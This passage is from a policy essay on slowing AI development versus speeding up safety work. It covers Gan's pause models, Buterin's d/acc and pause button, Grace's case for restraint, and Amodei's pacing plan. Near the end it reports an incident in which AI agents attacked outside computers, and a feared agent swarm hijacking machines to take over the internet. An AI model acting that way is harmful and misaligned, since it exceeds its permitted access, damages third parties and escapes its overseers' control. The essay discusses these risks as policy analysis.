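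An overhang cancels the whole delay only if capability depends entirely on the inputs developers have at the time, those inputs kept growing at their normal rate during the pause, and the pause ends before the danger would otherwise have come. A ban on large training runs comes close to this case if companies can keep buying chips and inventing better methods.

A later pause can last beyond the date when the danger would have arrived without it. If it runs from the end of year 3 to the end of year 6, the danger can't arrive before the pause ends, even if developers then catch up completely. But in catching up, they would go from 6 units of capability to 12 almost at once, passing the dangerous level of 10. In the version of the example where some safety work needs strong models, researchers would get those models only on the day the danger arrived.

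How much builds up during a slowdown depends on what drives progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high.

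If he is right, stockpiled chips restore less of the lost progress than people usually assume, but unused methods could restore more. Suppose two thirds of the progress in the example comes from better algorithms and one third from more chips. If the three-year pause stops research but not chip purchases, companies recover 2 of the 6 missed units and the danger arrives in year 7. If it stops chip purchases but not research, they recover 4 and the danger arrives in year 6. So a limit on the size of training runs gains little time if algorithmic research continues.

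Kaplan's point also makes leakage to rivals a bigger problem, because a rival has to buy chips but can learn a method from a paper, a leak or a new employee.

Chips still matter, because Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments, so an overhang may show up as faster research after the pause instead of one sudden jump. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root. After a 12-month pause, developers have four times the chips and work twice as fast, so research that would have taken 18 months takes a little over 11, and the pause delays the end by only 5.2 months. By the same formula, a 12-month pause that starts in month 15 delays the end by about 10.6 months, because developers have little work left in which to make up the lost time.

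### A model of what the time is worth

Gan's paper is mainly about the last requirement, that safety work continues and achieves something. He asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

In his model, capability F rises from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months. The developer again puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and the rest serves customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger. The danger per month is

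[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

h is state risk, which in this model comes from running the current AI system and not from outside threats such as nuclear war. k is transition risk, the danger of each step up in capability, and "speed" is how fast capability is rising. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the danger. H is the total danger over all the months, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

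Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research gives, so Gan worked backwards from two judgments by the AI Futures Project. The project put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and judged that requiring developers to make a convincing case for safety could cut it to 40 percent. Gan treats the requirement as a year's pause at the start, with no growth in chips and the usual 5 percent of them going to safety. For such a pause to reduce the risk that much, each month of safety research must remove about 8.3 percent of the remaining danger. The accuracy of this "fitted" productivity depends on the two judgments.

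### What a year of lead buys

Gan compares six rules. Five slow the developer, and he sets each so that no stage of capability arrives more than 12 months late, the time he allows before a rival catches up. The sixth only moves chips from customers to safety research and delays nothing. The table gives the change in the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent, in percentage points. Each rule that slows the developer is reset to use the same 12 months at every level of safety productivity.

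| Rule | Fitted productivity | Half of it | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of chips for safety and customers, with the rest for capability research | −58.6 | −34.7 | −15.3 |
| 12-month pause, with the freed chips moved to safety | −54.8 | −35.0 | −20.8 |
| Minimum share for safety only, taken from customers | −29.1 | −14.9 | −7.4 |
| 12-month pause, with all chips serving customers | −12.3 | −8.2 | −6.4 |
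| Ceiling on danger per month | −10.5 | +20.8 | +24.5 |
| Waiting period before a new model may help build its successors | −6.8 | +6.4 | +12.1 |

At the fitted productivity, speeding up safety work without slowing anything lowers the risk by 29 points, while a pause that gives safety research no chips lowers it by 12. A pause that moves the freed chips to safety lowers it by 55, more than the other two combined. This comparison is rough because the rules move different amounts of computing power. But there is reason to expect a larger combined effect, because the amount of safety work done is its speed multiplied by the time available, so raising one makes the other more valuable.

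The ceiling and the waiting period do badly when safety research is weak because they delay the developer mostly near the end, when running the current model is most dangerous. The ceiling does much better if stronger models make safety research more productive. If that productivity triples over the period, the ceiling lowers the risk by 65 points, slightly more than the minimum shares do. But the ceiling raises the risk by about 24 points if a fifth of the chips used for safety research also advance capability.

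Gan also considers the case where safety research achieves nothing. The rule that only adds safety research then affects only what customers receive. The minimum shares that had worked best raise the risk by 5.4 points and the waiting period raises it by 16.8, because the developer spends longer with dangerous models and learns nothing useful. A pause near the start still lowers the risk by 4.9 points, because the developer waits while its model is fairly safe and the overhang then gives it enough chips to get through the dangerous stages quickly. A 12-month pause from month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points. Gan assumes here that transition risk is only proportional to speed. In the worse case that Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider, catching up quickly would add danger.

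### How a lower monthly danger can add up to more

The ceiling on danger is the clearest example of how a slowdown can backfire. Gan sets it at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. A developer nearing the ceiling slows just enough to stay under it and moves the freed chips to safety research. If that research is weak, it needs much longer to make each stage safe enough.

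At full speed, the danger adds up to 1.39 over 18 months, which is what a 75 percent chance of catastrophe means in the model. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling would reach the same total in about 28 months. With a quarter of the fitted productivity, the ceiling delays the developer by 52 months, so the whole process can take up to 70. The danger is lower in the worst months, but it lasts so long that the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 percent to 95.1, an increase of 20.1 points. (The 24.5 in the earlier table is for a looser ceiling that uses only 12 months.)

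The 20.1 figure depends on a choice about what to hold constant when safety research is weaker. Gan reduces the underlying danger so that the risk at full speed remains 75 percent. This suits someone who is fairly confident of the 75 percent but unsure how much of it safety research can remove. The alternative is to keep the underlying danger the same, so that weaker research makes full speed riskier too. Gan reports both:

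| Safety productivity | Held constant | Risk at full speed | Risk under the ceiling | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | either | 75% | 64.5% | 12 months |
| Half | risk at full speed | 75% | 81.6% | 25 months |
| Half | underlying danger | 93.5% | 88.1% | 33 months |
| A quarter | risk at full speed | 75% | 95.1% | 52 months |
| A quarter | underlying danger | 97.9% | 98.6% | 76 months |

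With the underlying danger held constant, the ceiling lowers the risk by 5.4 points at half the fitted productivity, instead of raising it by 6.6. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, it still raises the risk, but by only 0.7 points, because a catastrophe is nearly certain anyway. Holding the danger constant seems more natural for a regulator who faces one particular technology and discovers that safety research is weaker than hoped, since the discovery wouldn't make the technology less dangerous. So a ceiling can still backfire, but the 20-point figure mostly reflects the convention. The result at half productivity also depends on the length of the period. If development takes 36 months at full speed, the ceiling makes almost no difference there, even when the risk at full speed stays at 75 percent.

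The delays are long under both conventions. At half the fitted productivity, meeting the ceiling takes more than two years, about twice as long as a rival would need to catch up. Gan's model doesn't include a rival, so his figures leave out the danger that one overtakes the developer during the delay.

### Promising both safety and a date

A regulator who wants to stay ahead of a rival has to promise limits on danger and delay, and Gan works out when it can keep both promises. Before any safety research, the state risk of the final model is about 57 times the ceiling. Cutting it to the ceiling takes at least 4.05 units of knowledge, the natural logarithm of 57. Even if every chip went to safety research, a developer with the fitted productivity would learn only about 0.24 units a month, so it would need at least 17 months. That fits within the 30 months that the deadline allows (18 plus a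 year's lead), but if productivity is below about 57 percent of the fitted value, it no longer fits and the regulator has to break one of the promises. The threshold stays the same if the risk at full speed is 25 or 5 percent instead of 75, as long as the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion.

One policy comes fairly close to this limit. The developer first uses all its chips for safety research for up to a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so repeating the path takes 12.5 percent of them instead of 50, leaving the rest for safety research. The developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value.

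The policy depends on early safety knowledge remaining useful for later models, and Amodei and Bostrom both have reasons to doubt that it will. If half of that knowledge does not carry over, productivity would have to be 107 percent of the fitted value for the policy to work, so it would fail even if the original guess were correct.

The choice between an early and a late pause matters less for the total risk. If early knowledge keeps its value, a 12-month pause with extra safety research works best at the start. If early knowledge loses half its value and stronger models make research three times as productive, the best pause starts in month 9 and lowers the risk by 47.9 points, but one that starts immediately still lowers it by 44.8 points.

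Customers bear most of this cost. At the fitted productivity, the cheapest version of the policy spends 7.5 months only on safety research, and customers get no AI services during that time. They lose 52 percent of the value of those services over the first two years and 4.1 percent over five years.

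## Why many proponents endorse only the speeding half

In Gan's model, a pause and extra safety research work better together than apart, yet many supporters of DTD ask only for more protective work. Some think slowing AI is impossible at present, so they would have a reason to support it if that changed. Others think AI should not be slowed even if it could be.

### How slowing dropped out

Bostrom's 2002 definition put slowing first, but Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 version didn't specifically require it. They wanted safety to outpace capability, and slowing capability work is only one way to achieve that.

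In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord wrote that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that people may be able to reduce existential risk by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom had started from almost the same premise and called for delaying dangerous technologies as well as developing protective ones. Ord leaves out delay, which is easier to achieve than prevention.

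Slowing received even less emphasis in d/acc, the programme of Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) presented d/acc to effective altruists as a rebranding of DTD, and still wrote that technologies that favour attackers "should be discouraged". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) described the core idea as building defensive technologies without giving central authorities more power. He conceded that his first essay had no specific strategy to "slow down the bad", beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

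### What d/acc asks people to build

The name d/acc plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology in general to advance faster. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin shares the movement's view that delay does serious harm. He notes that both world wars are visible on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, though gains from better food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. But he doubts that the pursuit of profit alone leads people to the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because people worked for decades to lower their price.

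His main claim is that the balance between attack and defence shapes politics as well as safety. Where defence is easy, people lose less to conflict and have less need of a powerful protector. Switzerland, he argues, could leave most power with its cantons partly because its mountains are hard to invade. He wants technology to give everyone a similar advantage, and sorts the candidates into four kinds:

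| Kind of defence | What it protects against | Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | war and broken supply chains | resilient infrastructure, satellite internet |
| Biological | natural and engineered pandemics | air filtering, early detection, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | attacks where people agree who the attacker is | secure chips in phones, proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true |
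| Information | scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who is at fault | prediction markets, crowd-written corrections on social media |

In a scenario set in 2042, Buterin imagines a virus that might have been five times worse than Covid if it had appeared twenty years earlier. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. It dies out within two months because about 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Nobody has to close a city or make vaccination compulsory. Buterin values defence partly because it replaces such coercion.

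Buterin's programme differs from Bostrom's principle because it is decentralised. Bostrom counted surveillance as risk-reducing in 2002, whereas Buterin rejects protections that depend on a central authority because he thinks the authority is often a source of risk.

An experiment with charitable funding helps to explain why Buterin concentrates on speeding things up. He advised Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that uses many small donations to decide how to divide a larger pot of money. In one round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whose work other people considered harmful. For the next round, he proposed letting donors pay a dollar to reduce a project's share, and many people hated it. He concluded that groups find it much harder to agree on penalties than on rewards. This is one episode in one community, but the same difficulty may apply to slowing a technology, which means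 penalising somebody's work in a way that speeding one up usually doesn't.

Buterin also thinks developers are easier to persuade of the speeding half. In his 2023 account, the AI safety movement mainly told developers to stop, while e/acc told them they were already heroes. d/acc tells them to keep building, for profit if they like, but to be more selective about what they build. For AI, he suggested tools that extend human thinking, later brain-computer interfaces, and eventually a merger of people and machines. He expected somebody to build a superintelligence sooner or later unless a world government could detect and stop every small group with a few computers.

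### The pause button inside d/acc

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI. They said d/acc might work if strong AI were 50 years away, but that it could arrive in three years, and superintelligence three years later. On that schedule, people would have to slow dangerous work as well as speed up defences. In 2025 Buterin responded by considering what he would support if the danger were high and time were short.

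His first choice is legal liability. Users of AI systems would pay for the harm they cause, and perhaps the companies that provide or develop the systems would too. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI system hacks into equipment that they own or operate and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give them a reason to secure the equipment, so the rule would mostly speed up defence.

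If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI machines, but not consumer devices, would contain a chip that lets them run only if they receive three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signers could only authorise all or none. This would make it hard for a government to exempt its own army, and Buterin considers armies the likeliest source of a disaster.

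So the best-known speeding programme, Buterin's, is conditional. He would begin with defence and keep a drastic slowdown in reserve for when AI systems close to superintelligence show signs of causing catastrophic damage. He calls liability and the pause button temporary stopgaps, because a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. The pause would give people time to build defences, and he thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

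In the worked example, suppose capability work is proportional to computing power, and a pause cuts computing power by 90 percent for two years from the end of year 3. Capability work then advances by 0.4 units during the pause instead of 4, and the danger arrives in year 6.8 instead of year 5. If safety work continues at its old rate, researchers finish 6.8 of the 8 units. To finish all 8, they would have to work 60 percent faster during the pause, far less than the hundredfold gain Buterin has in mind. But if safety work also depends entirely on computing power, researchers finish only 5 units, the same as without a pause. The pause button helps most if people can do safety work, or build other defences, without many chips.

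Progress in algorithms could also weaken the effect of a cut in computing power. If better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, two years of progress would make up for a ninefold cut. Researchers with a tenth of the chips would probably find such methods more slowly, though.

Buterin has mostly treated pausing AI as a capability to prepare rather than a policy to adopt now. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. According to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, Buterin replied that people should build the pause button instead of slowing AI immediately. His position isn't entirely fixed, though. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, has reported that he is open to limiting the supply of industrial hardware to delay artificial general intelligence,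 meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

Buterin has been firmer about who should not speed up. In November 2026 he criticised Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, over what Alexander calls "Plan C". Under this plan, as Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the AI companies that care most about safety race to build as large a lead as they can, then pause among themselves just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent and use the lead to make their system safe. Buterin thinks this amounts to the openly nationalist case for racing, because in both cases people who believe they are the good side accelerate the dangerous technology.

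EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also reports Buterin's argument that if several laboratories followed such a plan, each would regard the others as the threat. He instead proposes public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Public access is in tension with his pause button, because people who already hold a strong model can keep using it on whatever hardware the pause leaves running. Still, Buterin clearly does not count a careful company getting ahead faster as speeding up protection.

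### Reasons for thinking that slowing is impracticable

Ord prefers protection because prevention is difficult, and Buterin gives a similar reason. Buterin writes that slowing technology is unstable because whoever finds deniable ways to cheat gets ahead. He grants that it has worked to some extent in some contexts, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but says that it cannot work forever. His argument is a reason to doubt a permanent halt, but not a delay of a few years like his own pause button.

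Katja Grace, a researcher at the organisation AI Impacts, collected many more reasons of this sort in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Some came from Alexander, who had argued that a campaign would mostly slow American companies, specifically the most careful ones, and so leave others to determine the outcome. Others came from conversations in which people told Grace that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone the public, and that regulators understood too little to make good rules.

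Grace's main reply is that her colleagues judged slowing AI by a different standard than alignment. For a decade and a half, people worried about AI had tried to work out how to build a superintelligence that would do what people want. They knew this was extraordinarily hard and put great effort into it. When somebody suggested slowing AI down instead, the same people noted that it was hard and dropped the subject. Grace remarks that if Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, had treated alignment this way in 2005, he would have given up.

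The rate model makes her point more exact. A campaign with a 5 percent chance of slowing capability work enough is worth as much to the safety margin as a research programme with a 5 percent chance of speeding up safety work enough. So it makes no sense to reject the campaign as a long shot and fund the research because the stakes are high. Buterin made a similar point when somebody called his pause button naive, replying that almost all proposals for dealing with strong AI are difficult to some extent, according to Coinlive.

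Even by the same standard, slowing AI may well have a lower chance of success than speeding up safety. A safety researcher can make progress without anybody's permission, while most ways of slowing AI need the consent of people who would lose money. Sandberg also argues that one good funder is enough to start a useful project, but a ban works only if every company holds back. Grace's argument is only against dismissing slowing without an estimate, as she thought people were doing.

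She also suspects that people habitually treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited. They dismiss a delay because it can't last forever, or a rule because it won't stop every project. But a delay of a year or two gives safety researchers that much more time, and gives public opinion and international relations time to change. As an example of how quickly opinion can change, Grace cites February 2020, when many people changed their minds about Covid.

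Grace then questions whether companies and countries have a reason to race. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build a powerful weapon or AI system. A player who builds gives up 1 unit. If only one builds, that player takes 10 units from the other, and if both build, neither takes anything. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a chance p that everything is destroyed and both players lose 10 units.

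If the other player holds back, building is worth −1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 9 − 20p, and holding back is worth nothing. Building is therefore the better choice only if p is below 45 percent. If the other player builds, holding back loses 10 units whatever happens, while building loses 1 + 10p, which is less as long as p is below 90 percent. The best choice in each case is:

| Chance that building destroys everything | If the other player builds | If the other player holds back |
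|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | build | build |
| 45% to 90% | build | hold back |
| Above 90% | hold back | hold back |

The top row is an ordinary arms race, in which both sides are tempted to cheat on an agreement to hold back. In the middle row, each player wants to do whatever the other does, so two players who trust each other can both hold back without being tempted to cheat. Grace works through the case where p is 50 percent.

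Her numbers are made up, as she says, and she notes that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the 45 percent threshold falls to about 8 percent. The 90 percent threshold doesn't move, because a player who holds back still dies if the other player's system destroys everything. So a higher stake makes mutual restraint much easier to sustain, but it doesn't change the choice of a player who expects the other to build. A player who believes the danger is 2 percent builds in either case, so a slowdown depends partly on what people in each company and government believe about the danger.

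In a more elaborate model, Grace lets two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and lets half of one developer's safety work benefit the other. In one case, AI is only moderately dangerous and one developer works only on capabilities, yet the other still does best by working only on safety and losing the race. Its safety work makes the winner's system safer, which is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. The result depends on the assumptions, and Grace concludes only that the case for racing is much less obvious than people suppose.

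She also thinks people overestimate how formal an agreement has to be. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty, because everyone can see it is a bad idea. If building a certain kind of AI system is bad even for those who build it, spreading good information might be enough. Where opinions differ, stigma and similar local laws can have much of the effect of a treaty. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she says she has little evidence for this.

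Grace argues that people need far less understanding to obstruct a field than to improve it, so even poorly informed regulators would probably slow AI. This answers the worry that their rules would do nothing, but not the worry that the rules would slow the wrong things, including safety research.

### Cost, allies and motives

Another reason is Linch's argument that effort goes further in a small field such as AI safety. The argument implies that most people should put safety work first, but not that slowing AI would be a mistake, and it doesn't apply to anyone with an unusually easy way to slow AI.

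The other reason is that calling for restraint may alienate allies inside AI companies. Alexander had described such campaigns as a kind of betrayal of people who are friendly with the safety community and whose goodwill helps get safety taken seriously. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected regulation to fail and also to make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies and Luddites.

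Grace objects to the word "betrayal." Most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, and many already think the danger is serious, so asking for caution often serves their own aims. Objecting to their work also doesn't violate their rights, because they have no right to endanger everyone. If people are really worried that companies might retaliate, she thinks they should say so, because that is a fact about power and carries no moral weight. And even if a campaign by safety researchers did damage their friendships with AI researchers, people outside that community could still run one.

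Events since 2022 have weakened this reason. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, discusses slowing at length in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He treats the ability to restrain capabilities as one of three things that safe development needs, alongside progress on safety and the ability to judge risks. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now proposes pacing. Researchers also need not lose their jobs in a pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes one in which a company moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody else follows. These are all fairly friendly forms of restraint, however, and a campaign to shut a company down might still alienate allies.

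Grace lists motives that people are less likely to state. Some hope that AI will arrive in time to save their own lives. Some love technology and hate to look like Luddites, and others find minds too interesting to stop working on them. Many people dislike obstructing someone else's project, or think of sabotage and terrorism when they hear "slow down AI". These are Grace's impressions from conversations, but they fit a pattern of people dropping the slowing half without arguing against it.

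### Reasons for not slowing even if it were practicable

Jason Crawford, a writer who promotes technological progress, objects to Ord's reason for speeding up protection, which is that prevention may not be feasible. Crawford argues that most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should want them, and want them safe. He would speed up safety even where prevention is possible, so he rejects the slowing half itself, at least for technologies with large benefits.

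He is more cautious about technology in general than that suggests. He thinks technology creates safety when people make safety a goal, and probably creates risk by default when they aim for anything else. People have usually reacted to dangers only after somebody died. Even when they looked ahead, they often feared the wrong thing or ignored the warning. Early critics of X-rays worried that men would see through women's clothes, but nobody worried about radiation burns. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, foresaw that bacteria would become resistant, but doctors overprescribed antibiotics for years.

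Crawford accepts that reacting afterwards does not work for existential risks, so protection against them has to come first. If speeding up safety work is enough to achieve that, his position and the full principle recommend the same thing, and his has the advantage of requiring no delay. If it isn't enough, because some of the work has to happen in sequence or needs strong models, then wanting the technology "safely" means waiting for it. His objection is to slowing everything, which he calls a fundamental error, but Bostrom never asked for that.

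Buterin also thinks slowing is harmful in itself. He is uneasy about slowing even a single sector, because sectors depend on each other. But he makes an exception for AI, which he regards as a new kind of mind that might overtake people, so his general argument against delay doesn't settle whether to slow AI.

Others hold both kinds of reason. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), quotes Amodei as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. His view that a pause is undesirable therefore depends on a judgment about how hard safety is. Lifland's group, by contrast, thinks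 the safety work will take many years and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

### Technologies that people have slowed

Grace challenges the idea that restraint is unheard of by listing valuable technologies that people seem to have greatly slowed over safety or ethical concerns. She presents the list as guesses, and the cases don't all support the same conclusion.

Her most useful examples for AI are human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She argues that these could give a country an advantage, yet countries with very different cultures barely pursue them, even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies. These examples show that rivals, including China, can all hold back without a treaty. But the advantage would take decades to appear and the public finds the technology repugnant,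 whereas AI companies already sell a product that people want.

Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium in the 1970s. They followed it with guidelines that prohibited some experiments and allowed others. Of all the cases, this is the closest to what Bostrom recommends, since the researchers delayed the dangerous work until they had rules for doing it safely. But they were a small group of academics, and no large industry was waiting for their results.

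Opponents slowed nuclear power, fracking and genetically modified food, which all had large industries. They did so unevenly, so some countries held back while others went on. Holding back still protects a country from a local danger such as a polluted water supply, but it delays a system that could threaten everybody only until the remaining developers build it.

Grace and Buterin both cite nuclear non-proliferation, which is good evidence that rival powers can restrain a technology of great military value for decades. But it worked by limiting the number of countries with weapons and left the existing powers armed, so it resembles a monopoly more than a delay. Grace also describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and others kept nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. Some scientists sent their papers to journals to establish that they were first, but asked the journals to delay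 publication indefinitely. This slowed a rival while the scientists' own side continued its research. A company could do the same today by publishing fewer of its methods.

Vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that can cause fatal disease, are the most uncomfortable example. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. One regulator apparently held up a very valuable technology for about thirty years, and because vaccines are protective, it was a technology DTD would speed up. Buterin complains of the same caution over Covid tests and malaria vaccines. These cases show that governments can slow a technology, but they also give reason to fear that a general habit of caution will delay protections along with dangers.

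Grace uses penicillin to show that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though no one was trying to slow its development and about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. The case is little help in judging how hard it would be to slow AI, where companies are already investing heavily. But it suggests that useful protections can go unused for years because nobody pays for them, which is a good argument for the speeding half.

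The list shows that people have slowed valuable technologies before. It is weaker evidence that they could slow one with as much commercial demand as AI, because in the most complete cases of restraint, few companies were trying to sell the technology.

### How many people hold the speeding-only view

The evidence that safety-minded people neglected slowing comes mostly from personal observation. Grace calls her view of the AI safety community a "one-person window" and allows that things might look different in Washington, or in other conversations in Berkeley. The surveys that she and Buterin cite instead measure how AI researchers in general estimate the risk of extinction. In 2022 the median machine-learning researcher surveyed put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, but a person can hold that estimate and still oppose slowing, for example because of Bostrom's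 person-affecting argument.

In 2023 Buterin ran nine polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or controlled for those ten years by a single company, government or international body. A majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. He found this surprising, and wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing schemes that favour a few developers. The polls were small, the respondents were self-selected, and they had no option to let everyone proceed. The results show that people who follow Buterin distrust monopoly more than they fear delay, but neither these polls nor the 2022 survey shows how many AI safety researchers favour slowing.

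Individual changes of position are easier to document. Alexander supplied several of the reasons that Grace answered in 2022. In a late 2026 reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he wrote that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety. He still defends racing as a last resort if both fail. His objection to slowing alone would therefore disappear if others agreed to stop too.

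Support for some form of slowing has also spread beyond people who worry about extinction. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) describes a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco, which grows and shrinks by the week, that somebody should perhaps pace the development of the strongest models. Leicht considers a pause a blunder if developers resume in a worse position, but expects governments to attempt pacing soon. He warns that nobody has yet said what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack measures its supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits it might not bring.

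## Proposals for slowing AI, from waiting periods to a pause

Proposals for slowing AI range from a two-week wait before a company uses a new model in its own research to an international ban on building superintelligence. They differ most in how much time they would gain. Some of their proponents have also said how much time they think safety work needs, so the two amounts can be compared.

### Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint

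Carlsmith names three abilities needed to develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. The speeding half of DTD aims roughly at safety progress, and the slowing half needs capability restraint. Risk evaluation belongs to neither half, but it is needed to judge how much of each is necessary.

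In the worked example, the danger arrives in year 5 with 3 units of safety work undone. Developers who could evaluate risks but not hold back would foresee the shortfall but still reach the danger before finishing the work. If they could hold back but not evaluate risks, they might stop in year 1, when there was little to study, or in year 6, after the danger had arrived. If they could do both but made no safety progress, waiting would not make them any safer, however long it lasted.

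Carlsmith's basic argument for restraint is that safety progress takes time, and people will fail if they build the next generation of AI systems too soon. AI systems that do alignment research would help a great deal, but it would still matter how long they had. Opponents can deny that restraint will ever be necessary for survival. If they admit that it might be, Carlsmith thinks their position amounts to a plan to die in those cases. That is a little unfair to someone who expects any attempt at restraint to fail or make things worse, but it is a good reply to anyone who ignores the possibility that restraint will be necessary.

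He is most confident about preparing the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes". People can support that even if they disagree about whether to slow down today. Buterin's pause button is based on the same idea.

Carlsmith is much less sure that restraint would work in practice. Advanced chips give governments a lot of leverage, because frontier research needs large numbers of them and they come from a very specific supply chain. Algorithmic research is harder to monitor, and it lets any chips that escape the controls do more over time. Suppose 2 percent of the world's chips stay outside an agreement and better methods triple what each chip can do every year. After three years, those chips can do the work that 54 percent of the world's chips could do at the start, provided their owners have the latest methods.

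Countries that agree to restrain AI development also need a way to decide when it can proceed. Carlsmith calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps "green-lighting". He thinks green-lighting would be hard to organise among countries that don't trust each other, because a joint body would struggle to judge a system's safety without seeing algorithms that its owners want to keep secret. He also worries that such a body would concentrate power over AI, and that badly judged restraint would give authoritarian governments an advantage or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

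### Why Amodei now wants to slow capabilities

For most of Anthropic's existence, Amodei's answer to the danger was to invest in safety while building at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this "Race to the Top" was meant to work. Anthropic would adopt careful practices, publish its safety methods and attract people who cared about them, and other companies would copy the practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

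Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy leads other companies to join races for both better safety practices and superintelligence. If the industry's best practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, the safety gains don't make up for the added competition to build superintelligence.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough. His main new reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In the rate model, c had begun to rise on its own, and he did not expect s to keep up. His other reason was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could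 take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead and the loss of AI's benefits are much stronger reasons against keeping c at zero for a long time than against a modest cut. A country that slows down by less than its lead is still ahead, and the benefits arrive a little later. So it is consistent to want a slowdown and oppose a pause, as long as a modest slowdown is enough.

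The September plan has three steps. Under the first, every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors bank regulators place inside banks. Without evaluators, nobody could verify a promise to slow down, though they don't delay anything themselves. Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.

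In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some of these agreements risky, so governments would have to help. In the third step, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China, while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports.

The November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. As Mowshowitz quotes him, Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies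 from lawsuits.

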